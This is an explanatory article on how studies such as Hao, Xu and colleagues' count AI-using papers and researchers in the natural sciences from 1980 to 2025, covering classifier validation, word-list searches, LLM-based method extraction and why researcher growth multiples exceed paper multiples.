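# The growth of AI use in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2024: papers, researchers and the machine learning, deep learning and large language model eras

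## What is counted as an AI paper or a researcher using AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) was nearly absent from the natural sciences in 1980 and is now a familiar research tool, though most papers still don't use it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 and found 310,957 that use AI, or 0.75%. Over that time, the share of papers using AI grew between 11-fold (in geology) and 52-fold (in biology), and the share of researchers using it grew between 135-fold and 362-fold. Growth sped up in each successive era of the technology (machine learning, deep learning and large language models).

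Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) posted the study as a preprint and published it under the same title in Nature in January 2026. It is the fullest count for the natural sciences, but other groups' figures for the same years can be several times higher. Much of the disagreement is over which techniques are AI, what a paper must do with them to count, and what total to divide by.

### Which techniques are AI

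In the early papers, AI often meant rules that people wrote by hand. Expert systems were the most common AI method in the papers from 1980 to 1990 identified by Hao and colleagues. These systems store specialists' rules of thumb, such as that a rock with a certain mineral and texture may contain a certain ore, and apply them to new cases.

Machine learning replaces most hand-written rules. The programmer supplies examples with known answers, such as blood measurements from several hundred patients and a record of who later developed diabetes, and an algorithm searches for the formula that best reproduces those answers. The formula is then used to predict whether a new patient will develop diabetes. The idea is old in medicine, and two diabetes-prediction studies from 2020 and 2021 still build on a 1988 paper about a learning algorithm called ADAP.

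A neural network is a kind of machine-learning model made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the last layer's output matches the known answers. Medical researchers use such networks to sort images, for instance to tell a malignant skin lesion from a harmless one.

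Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, usually trained on large amounts of data. With older methods, a person had to choose which features of an image or a molecule the program should use. A deep network starts from something much closer to the raw data and learns during training which features matter. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold. Its developers trained it on proteins whose three-dimensional structure was already known, and it predicts the structure of others without the long laboratory work once needed. Work on AlphaFold earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

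A large language model (LLM) is a deep neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and write prose or computer code. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, made LLMs widely known. Some chemists and materials scientists have since connected LLMs to automated laboratory equipment to help choose and run experiments.

Each of the last three is a special case of the one before it, and all are machine learning. The outer boundary of the field is much less clear. Principal component analysis reduces many correlated measurements to a few, and statisticians were using it decades before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is a staple of medical statistics. Hao and colleagues list both among the AI methods in the papers they identified, and logistic regression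 is first on their list for chemistry in 1980 to 1990. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), an analysis of 227 million scholarly works of all kinds from 1960 to 2024, treats both as conventional statistics. The two positions differ somewhat less than they appear to, because Hao and colleagues drew up their lists from papers they had already classed as AI, and using logistic regression was not enough for a paper to be included. The choice probably matters most for the early decades, when few papers used other methods that could be counted as AI.

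### What a paper can have to do with AI

A paper can develop AI, use it as a research method, discuss it, or be produced with its help without mentioning it. Castro-Torres and colleagues draw roughly these distinctions. They treat the last kind, such as asking a chatbot to check spelling or help with code, as a shallow use with little effect on the science itself. The examples in this table are invented.

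| Relation to AI | Example | Does a search of abstracts catch it? | Does it use AI as a research method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Engineers propose a neural network that trains in half the time, and the abstract describes its design | Yes | No |
| Using as a method | Geologists train a neural network on photographs of drill cores, and the abstract gives its accuracy in telling sandstone from siltstone | Yes | Yes |
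| Discussing | Sociologists interview forty radiologists about their trust in artificial intelligence | Yes | No |
| Using silently | Hydrologists measure nitrate in sixty wells; a chatbot corrected their English and wrote their plotting script, and the abstract mentions only wells and nitrate | No | No |

An AI-engaged paper has an AI term in its abstract, for whatever reason, so the first three examples all qualify. The term "AI-engaged" comes from *Oil & Water?* by Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), who searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers published from 1985 to 2022 in 20 fields for a list of AI terms. An AI-augmented paper uses an AI method for research in a science other than computer science or mathematics, judging by its title and abstract. Only the drill-core paper qualifies. Hao and colleagues set out to count AI-augmented papers, using a trained classifier instead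 of a word list.

A team that builds a new network to solve a problem in materials science both develops and uses AI, and Castro-Torres and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in problem-driven research. The count by Hao and colleagues may also include papers that don't use AI. To check their classifier, they asked human experts whether each paper was "an AI paper", and an expert could reasonably say yes to the interviews with radiologists, even though that study doesn't use AI.

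Whether one counts papers that mention AI or papers that use it matters more in some fields than in others. Castro-Torres and colleagues measured both AI terms in abstracts and the use of AI as a method. The two counts were close until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences. After those years the count of AI terms was clearly higher, presumably because people in these fields had begun to write about AI as well as use it. In the physical sciences and engineering, the count of terms has been higher throughout.

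The table also leaves out a case in which the geologists could use their neural network for one step of a long analysis and mention it only on page six. A search of abstracts would miss their paper, even though they report using AI and the use is not trivial. In a sample of about 348,000 papers from the journal PLOS ONE, Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 2.1% when they read the abstracts and 7.6% when they read the methods sections. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach misses "subtle and unmentioned forms of AI use". Detecting the chatbot that polished the hydrologists' English requires a different kind of study that looks for traces in the wording. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 1.1 million papers and preprints from 2020 to 2024 in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*.

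### Who counts as a researcher using AI

Hao and colleagues did not survey researchers about their use of AI. They count scientists as using AI if they have published an AI-augmented paper. If eight people sign an AI-augmented paper on drill cores, all eight count, including one who only operated the drill. A hydrologist who uses a chatbot every day but has never published an AI-augmented paper does not count.

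The scientific publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024, and 31% said they used AI for their work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*. That figure includes people who use ChatGPT for tasks that never show up in an abstract. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. The survey figure and a count based on abstracts can't be used to check each other, since a person can easily be included in one and not the other.

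### Shares and multiples

The paper share is the percentage of papers in a given discipline and period that are AI papers. The researcher share is the percentage of researchers in that discipline and period who count as using AI. The growth multiple is the share at the end of a period divided by the share at its start.

The share of papers that use AI can grow by a large multiple and still be small. For example, a hypothetical discipline publishes 10,000 papers in 1980, two of which use AI (0.02%), and 50,000 in 2024, of which 500 use AI (1%). Its growth multiple is 50, or about 9% a year over 44 years. The number of AI papers rises 250-fold, but a factor of five comes from the growth of the discipline itself, which is the reason for working with shares. Another discipline whose share rises from 4% to 12% over the same period has a multiple of only 3, but its final share is twelve times that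 of the first.

Multiples are also sensitive to small changes in the starting number when that number is tiny. If the first discipline had published one AI paper in 1980 instead of two, its multiple would be 100, and with four it would be 25. The effect is milder in real disciplines, which publish far more than 10,000 papers a year, but a multiple that starts from 1980 always depends on a handful of early papers and on whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

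The 0.75% figure pools 45 years, and hardly anyone used AI in most of them, so it is well below the share for any recent year. Duede and colleagues report that nearly 9% of papers were AI-engaged in 2022. Their figure is higher because it covers a single late year rather than the whole period, counts any mention of AI rather than only its use, and includes computer science among its fields.

The denominator can also differ. Castro-Torres and colleagues count only works whose abstracts report a research method, reasoning that a theoretical essay would not be expected to use AI. This is sensible, but it makes their percentages higher than if they had divided by all published works.

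Some percentages that look like shares of papers are scores calculated in a different way. Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, used 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 to score each discipline's use of AI. They took two- and three-word phrases from AI papers, such as "deep learning", and calculated how frequent each phrase was in those papers and in the discipline's own papers. They multiplied the two frequencies for each phrase, then added up the products. Computer science scored 1.3% in 2019, which does not mean that 1.3% of computer science papers used AI. The scores are useful for following one discipline over time or for ranking disciplines, but they cannot be compared with shares of papers.

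### Which papers Hao and colleagues searched

The papers come from OpenAlex, a free and open database of scholarly works run by a non-profit. It opened in January 2022 as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, which Gao and Wang had used and which Microsoft discontinued in 2021. OpenAlex took over the Microsoft records and adds to them from other open sources, including Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for papers, and the medical index PubMed.

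In March 2025 the database held 265.7 million works. Hao and colleagues kept the English-language research papers published in journals and at conferences since 1980, about 66.1 million, and dropped records with an incomplete title or abstract. They then selected the 41,298,433 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. This excludes research in other languages, as well as engineering and environmental science papers that don't also belong to one of these six fields.

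Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics because most papers that invent or improve AI methods belong to those disciplines, and they wanted to study AI's effect on other sciences. The separation is imperfect because OpenAlex assigns topics automatically from the wording of titles and abstracts and can give a paper several. Hao and colleagues found 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning, that also belonged to one of their six natural sciences. They used these papers as training examples of AI research. If all of them were included in the final count, they make up about one in twelve of the AI-augmented papers, and many must be about AI methods and only loosely related to biology or physics.

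The six disciplines overlap much more. A paper on the chemistry of a cell membrane can count under both chemistry and biology. The discipline totals therefore add up to about 59.2 million, or an average of 1.4 disciplines per paper.

| Discipline | Papers (millions) | Percentage of the 41.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24.3 | 59 |
| Biology | 18.4 | 45 |
| Physics | 5.1 | 12 |
| Materials science | 4.8 | 12 |
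| Chemistry | 4.2 | 10 |
| Geology | 2.4 | 6 |

Any figure for the natural sciences as a whole therefore mostly reflects medicine and biology. If AI use in physics doubled, the total would rise only slightly. The counts for individual disciplines also overlap, since one paper on machine learning for tumour genetics can be counted in two of them.

The choice of database also affects every share, because the database supplies the denominator. Hao and colleagues could match only 23.6 million of their papers, or 57%, to the Web of Science, a more selective commercial index. In its roadmap for the year, OpenAlex (2026) reported adding 192 million works from repositories and from DataCite, a registry used heavily for research data, which brought its total to 477 million. Anyone who repeated the count now would start from a different set of records, although the filters for English and for journals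 and conferences would probably exclude much of the new material.

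## How are AI papers found among tens of millions, and how often is the count wrong?

In the study by Hao and colleagues, human experts labelled 1,320 papers and a program sorted all 41.3 million, so every share and growth multiple depends on the program's accuracy. Other groups searched abstracts for listed keywords or used a large language model to identify each study's methods. All of these approaches misclassify some papers, and even a small error rate can make the count unreliable for years when very few researchers used AI.

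### A classifier trained on AI journals

Hao and colleagues started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT converts a passage into numbers that capture some of its meaning, and a small extra layer can use those numbers to sort passages into categories. Many older models processed text word by word. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), which also tries to find AI articles, explains that BERT processes the whole passage at once. For each word, BERT calculates how much weight to give every other word. This calculation, called attention, gives "network" different numbers next to "neural" than next to "river".

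BERT comes pre-trained on a large body of general text. Hao and colleagues trained it further to recognise AI papers, and they describe the procedure in their preprint, first posted as *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024):

1. Their examples of AI were the 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences. As examples of everything else they took a random 1% of the remaining papers, 291,035 in all.
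2. They trained one BERT model on the titles and another on the abstracts. The title model uses at most 16 words or word fragments, and the abstract model at most 256. Each gives a probability that the paper is about AI, and the combined classifier averages the two.
3. They ran this first version over the whole database and averaged the results for each journal and conference. A venue with more than 100 papers and an average above 80% joined the list of AI venues, as did any with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name.
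4. They trained the models again on new examples, 31,311 from the wider set of AI venues and 231,258 from elsewhere.
5. They ran the best-performing combination over all the selected papers.

In both rounds, they held back a tenth of the examples to choose the best version. They also repeated AI examples during training because non-AI examples outnumbered them by about eleven to one in the first round.

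This approach requires no search terms, and it can use context. But the training examples are not ideal. Journals such as Machine Learning mostly publish new methods, while the aim was to find biologists and geologists who use them. A hydrology paper that mentions a neural network in one sentence of its abstract may not look much like an article from Machine Learning. The examples of "everything else" were drawn at random from ordinary journals, so they also contain some AI papers. If 0.75% of them used AI, about 2,200 were mislabeled, and these were the kind of paper the classifier was supposed to find.

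Hao and colleagues examine one case in which the classifier wrongly labelled a paper as AI. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, a 2005 geology paper, doesn't use AI, but the classifier gave high attention weights to "representing" and "deep". AI researchers write about how a model represents its data and about deep networks, whereas this paper used both words in their ordinary senses. Hao and colleagues argue from the classifier's overall accuracy that such mistakes are rare.

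### The check against experts

That accuracy figure comes from two groups of 110 papers in each of the six disciplines. Hao and colleagues recruited twelve people with experience of AI research, all trained in electrical engineering or computer science (one had also studied physics and another biology). Each person received three groups, so three people judged whether each paper was an AI paper, without seeing the classifier's result. The majority answer became the reference.

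Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when everyone always agrees and around 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The experts reached 0.964. If about half the papers were AI papers, that means all three agreed on all but roughly 36 of the 1,320. The F1-score in the last column compares the classifier with the experts' majority answer.

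| Era | Papers checked | Fleiss' kappa | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (1980–2014) | 737 | 0.971 | 0.852 |
| Deep learning (2015–2022) | 393 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Large language models (2023 onwards) | 190 | 0.935 | 0.892 |
| All | 1,320 | 0.964 | 0.875 |

Among the twelve groups, the F1-score ran from 0.826 in one of the geology groups to 0.935 in one of the medicine groups.

An F1-score doesn't show which way the errors go. Another way to write it is

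F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where hits are AI papers that the classifier flagged. A score of 0.875 fits a classifier that finds every AI paper but is right about only 78% of the papers it flags. It equally fits one that is always right but finds only 78% of AI papers. The first would put the number of AI papers 29% too high and the second 22% too low.

Hao and colleagues describe their sample of 1,320 papers as random, but it can't have been a plain random draw from each discipline. If 0.75% of papers are AI papers, such a draw would have produced about ten of them, or fewer than one per group. The reported F1-scores imply far more. A geology group and a materials science group, both covering 2023 onwards, each have 16 papers and a score of 0.941. With so few papers, only eight correctly identified AI papers and one error give that score, so at least half of each group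 were AI papers. In a chemistry group of 18 papers, a score of 0.900 implies nine correctly identified AI papers and two errors. AI papers probably made up about half of the whole sample.

The simplest way to get such a sample is to draw half of it from papers that the classifier had flagged and half from the rest. Nearly all the errors would then be false positives, because a few hundred unflagged papers contain very few AI papers. Precision would be about 78%, and the check would barely measure recall. Even if the classifier had missed half of all AI papers in the six disciplines, only about four of them would appear among 660 unflagged papers, and the F1-score would hardly change.

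Alternatively, Hao and colleagues may have found the extra AI papers without using the classifier. The errors would then be mostly misses, because the classifier flags only 0.75% of all papers and so can't raise many false alarms in a few hundred ordinary ones. Recall would be about 78%, and the precision of the full count would be unknown. The first explanation seems more likely, since the classifier's labels were already available and the one error that Hao and colleagues publish is a false alarm.

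The first preprint of the same study shows how little the F1-score constrains the count. In it, Hao and colleagues reported an F1-score of 0.876 and found that 1.57% of 67.9 million papers used AI, about twice the share in the published version. The final selection has 39% fewer papers overall but 71% fewer AI papers. If the classifier had stayed the same, the share of AI papers would have to be almost four times as high among the papers that were dropped as among those that remained. That is possible, but the classifier may well have become stricter too.

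### False alarms when AI papers are rare

Precision depends on how common AI papers are, even if the classifier itself never changes. Suppose it finds 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The second number is the false-positive rate. Precision is then

precision = 0.9 × share / (0.9 × share + 0.001 × (1 − share))

where the share is the true share of AI papers. The table applies this to a million papers.

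| True share | AI papers | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Share according to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 0.145% |
| 0.75% | 7,500 | 6,750 | 993 | 87% | 0.774% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 980 | 95% | 1.898% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because almost all papers in each row are non-AI papers. A thousand false alarms have little effect on the count when AI papers are plentiful. In an early decade, when perhaps 0.05% of papers used AI, false alarms would outnumber correctly identified AI papers by more than two to one. The count would be almost three times the true number at the start and about right at the end, which would make growth look smaller than it was.

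A false-positive rate of 0.1% is about the right order of magnitude for the real classifier. If 22% of the 310,957 papers it flagged are false alarms, that is about 69,000 papers, or 0.17% of all non-AI papers. But the rate probably varied from year to year. If a discipline's flagged share rose 50-fold to 2%, it must have started at 0.04%. That share includes false alarms, so the discipline's false-positive rate at the start can't have been above 0.04%. A lower rate in the early years would make sense, because fewer abstracts in the 1980s contained phrases that sound like modern AI.

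A lower false-positive rate doesn't remove the problem if AI papers were also rarer. With a true share of 0.02% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%, more than half the flagged papers would still not be AI papers. The expert check is somewhat reassuring, because its F1-score of 0.852 implies a precision of about 74% for 1980 to 2014 as a whole, if half the sample did come from flagged papers. But the check doesn't give a separate precision for the first few years, which the growth multiples depend on.

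### Word lists and phrases

Duede and colleagues counted a paper as AI-engaged if it contained even one term from a list, rather than training a classifier. They put most of their effort into the list. They started with a few obvious terms, such as "machine learning" and "deep neural network", then downloaded the papers in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a preprint server, and ran word2vec on the text.

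Word2vec represents each word as a long row of numbers, with similar rows for words used in similar contexts. For each starting term, Duede and colleagues added the ten terms with the most similar numbers to the list. AI researchers at the University of Chicago, Harvard and Argonne National Laboratory then removed terms likely to cause false matches and added others they considered safe. The group expanded and pruned the list three times.

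The experts removed "hyperparameter" and "convolutional", which are also used in statistics and mathematics, and "ML", which usually means millilitres in a chemistry abstract. Removing such terms raises precision but lowers recall, since a paper that uses only "ML" for machine learning is no longer counted. The experts judged terms rather than papers, so precision and recall can't be calculated from their judgments alone.

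The list also reflects how people understand AI now, as Duede and colleagues intended. They note that researchers who worked on rule-based AI used a very different vocabulary. A 1986 abstract about an expert system for diagnosing infections could easily contain none of the listed terms. Hao and colleagues do count expert systems, so the two studies probably disagree most about the early years.

The rule that one term is enough is simple, and anyone can check why a paper was included. But it counts papers that only mention AI as well as those that use it. An abstract that ends by suggesting that future studies might try machine learning counts as much as one that reports training a neural network.

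Gao and Wang score each discipline by multiplying the frequencies of phrases in AI papers by their frequencies in the discipline's papers. The scores are hard to check because this method doesn't classify individual papers, so there is no list of flagged papers to show to an expert. An ambiguous phrase adds a little to a whole discipline's score, and the error can't be traced to particular papers.

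### Asking a language model about the methods

Castro-Torres and colleagues used a large language model to separate AI as a method from AI as a topic. They chose Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a research institute's own computers. In the first step, the model received an abstract and copied out the sentences describing how the study was done. In the second, it received only those sentences, listed the methods in them, and labelled each one as AI or not. An abstract that mentions machine learning in its opening sentence but then describes interviews should therefore not be counted. The job took 880 million runs of the model and about 92 hours on 96 graphics processors.

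The wording of the instructions could affect the answers, so Castro-Torres and colleagues tried three versions. One had no examples of methods, another had the same eight AI and eight non-AI examples for every abstract, and the third had sixteen examples chosen at random for each abstract. AI use in the physical sciences and engineering began its sustained rise in the late 1980s with all three versions.

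Five coders then checked 911 abstracts published since 2012, with three coders on each abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues chose the abstracts so that about a third came from each of the model's categories (no methods, non-AI methods and AI methods). Against the labels that the coders agreed on, the model had a precision of 83.0%, a recall of 96.2% and an F1-score of 0.891 for AI methods. These figures are a fairer test than the 85.8%, 97.9% and 0.914 it scored against the final labels, which the coders settled after a further round of reconciling their answers with the model's.

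The five coders agreed with one another much less than the experts did in the study by Hao and colleagues. Their raw agreement on whether a method was AI was 75.4%, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.64. Agreement was probably lower because the coders came from engineering, the social sciences and the life sciences and had to classify the methods in an abstract, whereas Hao and colleagues asked people from one technical background to judge the paper as a whole. The sample used by Hao and colleagues may also have been easier to classify, since most papers drawn at random from biology or medicine are plainly not about AI.

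Some of the model's mistakes were reviews that discuss AI without using it. Others came from terms that only look relevant, such as "artificial limb" and "autoinducer", a bacterial signalling molecule that biologists abbreviate to AI.

The recall of 96.2% is almost certainly too high for the literature as a whole, because a third of the sample came from papers that the model had labelled as AI. About 304 abstracts had the AI label, and about 252 of those labels were right. A recall of 96.2% then means that the model missed about ten AI papers among the other 607 abstracts, or 1.6%. If the model flags 3% of all papers, and 1.6% of the remaining 97% are also AI papers, recall falls to about 61%. Ten papers are too few to make that a reliable estimate, but they are enough to show that recall measured on a balanced sample doesn't apply to a literature in which AI is rare.

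### Abstracts against full text

To see how much AI use the abstracts leave out, Castro-Torres and colleagues applied the same two steps to the methods sections of the PLOS ONE papers. A search of the section headings found the methods section in 95.5% of cases, and a program that compares meanings picked the closest match in the rest. The share of papers found to use AI was higher in the methods sections than in the abstracts in every field: 17.0% against 5.0% in the physical sciences and engineering, 7.1% against 1.6% in the life sciences, and 4.5% against 1.5% in the medical sciences.

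Up to 2019, the share of papers found to use AI was about five times as high when measured from methods sections as from abstracts (5.6% against 1.1%). For 2020 to 2024 it was 2.7 times as high (12.4% against 4.6%). AI use roughly doubled when measured from methods sections and quadrupled when measured from abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that authors have become more likely to report AI methods in the abstract in a recognisable way. If so, part of the growth in any abstract-based count comes from a change in how people write abstracts.

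The full-text figures are also imperfect. Castro-Torres and colleagues didn't check them by hand and expect some false positives, because a longer text has more places for a stray mention. PLOS ONE also publishes mostly quantitative studies, so its level of AI use isn't representative of all science.

Since ChatGPT appeared, full-text searches have had another source of false positives. Many papers now state whether the authors used AI to write them, and a search for model names will count these statements, even those that say the authors used no AI. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) filters them out by training SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers, on passages under headings that announce an AI disclosure. SciBERT reached an F1-score of 0.964 on disclosures, though the test labels also came largely from the headings and not from people reading the passages. ChatGPT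 accounted for 72.3% of the mentions the filter removed.

### Where statistics ends and AI begins

Even a perfect reader would have to decide what to do with methods that belong to both statistics and machine learning. Logistic regression is the clearest case. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

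A neural network with a single unit can do exactly the same calculation as logistic regression. Whether that calculation counts as AI depends on who uses it and why. A medical statistician may use it to estimate how much smoking raises the odds of a disease, and care mainly about the weight on smoking. A machine-learning researcher may care mainly about how often it correctly predicts which patients will fall ill.

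Principal component analysis is also used in two ways. It finds the combination of measurements that varies most across the data, then the next such combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A chemist can use it to reduce a spectrum of a thousand readings to three or four numbers, then either plot those numbers on a chart or feed them into a machine-learning model.

Hao and colleagues rank principal component analysis second among the AI methods in the papers they identified from 1991 to 2000, and first in chemistry from 1991 to 2005. Their lists also include nonlinear regression and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. One of their examples of a correct identification is a 2006 study of brain scans from healthy people, in which the classifier focused on the term "independent component analysis". This technique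 separates a mixture of signals into its sources, and many statisticians would not call it AI.

Castro-Torres and colleagues, who count logistic regression and principal component analysis as conventional statistics, used their lists of statistical terms for comparison and for the examples in two of the three sets of instructions they gave a language model. The model made the decisions, and when it had no examples it relied on what it had learned in training about the meaning of AI. Drawing up a list of AI terms was not easy for people either. The researchers asked four colleagues to classify 115 terms, and all four agreed that a term was AI in only 60 cases. When the coders read abstracts, they had trouble with elastic net regularisation, a form of regression that shrinks weights towards zero, and with Artificial Bee Colony, a search procedure that is modelled on foraging bees and adapts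 as it runs but doesn't learn from data.

The ambiguity can also affect the trend. Two hospital studies could fit the same logistic regression to the same records, but a 1998 abstract might report "a logistic regression analysis of risk factors for readmission" and a 2021 abstract "a machine learning model to predict readmission". The word list of Duede and colleagues would catch only the second, and the classifier of Hao and colleagues would probably do the same. If researchers have relabelled old methods in this way as machine learning became fashionable, a count of AI papers will rise even if the methods stay the same. None of these validation exercises tests for relabelling, since the people labelling the papers relied on the same wording as the program.

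### What the AI does in the paper

A yes-or-no label also groups very different papers together. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) use their 2025 framework to divide AI papers into four modes. They searched titles and abstracts for AI keywords, removed false matches with a filter built on GPT and SciBERT, and then assigned each remaining paper to a mode. The examples in the table are invented. The shares refer to 697,551 papers from 2004 to 2024 in all fields, including computer science.

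| Mode | What the authors do | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Apply an existing AI model to a problem in their field | Ecologists run a ready-made image classifier on photographs from forest cameras | 50% |
| Adaptation | Modify an AI model to suit a problem in their field | Seismologists redesign an image-recognition network to work on earthquake recordings | 41% |
| Foundational | Develop new AI methods | Computer scientists propose a faster way to train neural networks | 9% |
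| Discussion | Write about AI without using it | Physicians review the ethics of automated diagnosis | Left out |

Ding and colleagues wanted to study the use of AI, so they excluded discussion papers from their analysis. An AI-engaged paper can belong to any of the four modes. An AI-augmented paper should be a tool or adaptation paper, but Hao and colleagues' classifier can't confirm that because it gives only a single probability. Its training examples came from AI venues, which presumably contain many foundational papers, so it may recognise adaptation papers more easily than tool papers. An adaptation paper's abstract has to describe the model, whereas the abstract of an ecology paper that used a ready-made classifier may be mostly about the animals.

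*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a similar distinction for foundation models, large models that others can reuse for many purposes. It separates papers that use a model as it is from papers that customise it, for example by training it further on data from their own field. This distinction is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the researchers changed the model's weights. It would put the seismologists' retrained network, which might take a year of work, in the same category as a chemist's lightly fine-tuned language model, which might take an afternoon.

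## Why has the share of researchers using AI grown faster than the share of papers?

Between 1980 and 2025, the share of researchers using AI grew in six disciplines, from 135.46-fold in geology to 362.16-fold in physics, according to Hao and colleagues. The share of papers using AI grew only 11-fold to 52-fold. The most likely explanation is that a paper counts once, when it comes out, while a researcher who has published one AI paper can count as an AI user for years. The number of these researchers builds up even if the use of AI in new papers doesn't change.

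In geology, the share of papers using AI grew 10.70-fold, and the growth multiple for the share of researchers was 12.7 times as large. The ratio between the two multiples is at most 7 in biology and at least 7 in physics, because biology had the largest multiple for papers, 51.89, and physics had the largest for researchers.

The preprint's multiples for researchers ranged from 42.36 to 307.40. Between the two versions, the lowest more than tripled and the highest rose by 18%. Like the multiples for papers, these depend on a handful of early AI papers, so a change in the classifier or in the selection of papers can easily shift them this much.

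The recent levels also differ. The scale reaches 15% on the chart of researcher shares and 2% on the chart of paper shares.

### Who counts as an AI user in the growth series

In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues define an AI scientist as anyone who has published at least one AI-augmented paper at any time. It isn't clear whether they used the same rule for the growth series, which has a value for each of 543 months. They might count a geologist in March 2020 only if she published an AI paper that month, or they might count her if she had published one at any time up to then.

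The career label probably doesn't cover the years before a researcher first used AI. If it did, a physicist who first used AI in 2005 would already count as an AI user in 1980. Many people who published in 1980 had long careers ahead of them, and some later put their names on AI papers, so the 1980 share would be fairly high and a 362-fold rise would be hard to get.

It is also unclear how Hao and colleagues chose the 5,377,346 researchers in the series. The series can't include every author. Papers without AI have nearly seven authors on average, so 41.3 million papers carry about 285 million names. That would be 53 papers per researcher, far more than most scientists write. Hao and colleagues probably left out people who published only briefly, as they did in their career analysis. That analysis excluded people whose papers all fell within one year, people who led a project from their first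 paper, and people still publishing after 2022, whose careers weren't over. That left 2,282,029 people. The growth series runs to 2025, so it must include people who are still active.

Leaving out occasional authors probably raises the share of researchers using AI, because those who remain have written more papers and so have had more chances to have their name on one that uses AI.

### How the number of past users builds up

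Suppose that a fraction p of papers use AI, and that AI papers fall evenly across researchers, so that every paper a person writes has the same chance p of being one. The chance that a given paper doesn't use AI is 1 − p, and the chance that none of k papers does is (1 − p)^k. The share of researchers with at least one AI paper is therefore

researcher share = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When the result is small, it is close to k × p, so someone with ten papers is about ten times as likely to count as an AI user as someone with one.

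Now suppose p rises from 0.02% in 1980 to 1.5% in 2025, and everyone publishes three papers a year. The table compares several ways of counting. All the numbers are invented except the year the database search starts.

| What counts | 1980 | 2025 | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use AI | 0.02% | 1.5% | 75 |
| Researchers with an AI paper that year | 0.06% | 4.4% | 74 |
| Researchers with an AI paper in the past ten years, if p was 1.5% in all ten | 0.06% | 36% | 608 |
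| Researchers with an AI paper in the past ten years, if p rose by 10% a year | 0.06% | 26% | 438 |
| Researchers with an AI paper in the past ten years, if p rose by 10% a year and the search also covered the 1970s | 0.40% | 26% | 65 |

Counting the researchers who used AI in a given year, instead of the papers, gives almost the same growth multiple. At three papers per researcher a year, the share of researchers using AI is roughly three times the share of papers in both 1980 and 2025. The multiple is slightly lower for researchers because someone with two AI papers in a year counts only once.

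Counting everyone with an AI paper in the past ten years gives a very different result, because each person has 30 papers that could have used AI by 2025 but only three in 1980. The search starts in 1980, so it misses earlier papers. The 36% in the table assumes that AI's share of papers was 1.5% throughout the ten years to 2025, which is too high for a technique that is still spreading. If the share instead rose steadily by about 10% a year, 26% of researchers would have used AI by 2025, still 438 times the 1980 figure.

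In the last row, the search also covers the 1970s, when p also rises by 10% a year. The 1980 figure is nearly seven times as high because it includes people whose last AI paper came out in, say, 1976. The multiple drops to 65, lower than the multiple for papers. In this example, counting people who have ever used AI makes growth look faster only because the search has a starting date.

The distortion is also confined to the early years. Between 1980 and 1990, while the ten-year history fills up, the share of papers rises 2.6-fold and the share of people who have used AI rises 17.5-fold. From 1990 to 2025, the share of papers rises 29-fold and the share of people 25-fold. Real careers often last longer than ten years, so the distortion would fade more slowly in the real data. Anyone with the monthly figures could test the effect of the starting date by calculating the multiples from 1990 or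 2000 instead of 1980. If the researcher multiple then fell close to the paper multiple, the starting date would have caused most of the gap.

How much of the low 1980 figure is due to missing data depends on how much AI research there was before then. A few chemists and physicians were already trying out expert systems in the 1970s. If hardly anyone had used AI by 1980, the low starting count is correct, and the build-up of past users is a real historical change. However, the number of scientists who have ever used AI in their research can keep rising long after the use of AI in new papers has levelled off. With p fixed at 1.5%, the share of researchers who have used AI would rise from 4.4% after one year to 36% after ten.

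### Does this match the published figures?

The scale on Hao and colleagues' researcher chart reaches 15%, which suggests that they count people who have ever published an AI paper. Most people who publish in a given month publish only one paper that month. If the chart counted only that month's AI users, the researcher share would therefore be close to the paper share, at around 2% or less, and there would be little reason for such a high scale.

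The growth multiples also support this. If only current users were counted, the researcher multiple in geology should be close to 11, but it is 135. Some other change would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly 13. The candidates discussed below could contribute, but none looks large enough.

The 26% in the invented example is well above the top of the chart. One reason could be that most researchers publish fewer than three papers a year. With one paper a year, the 2025 figure falls to about 10% and the 1980 figure to 0.02%, but the 2025 figure is still more than 480 times the 1980 one.

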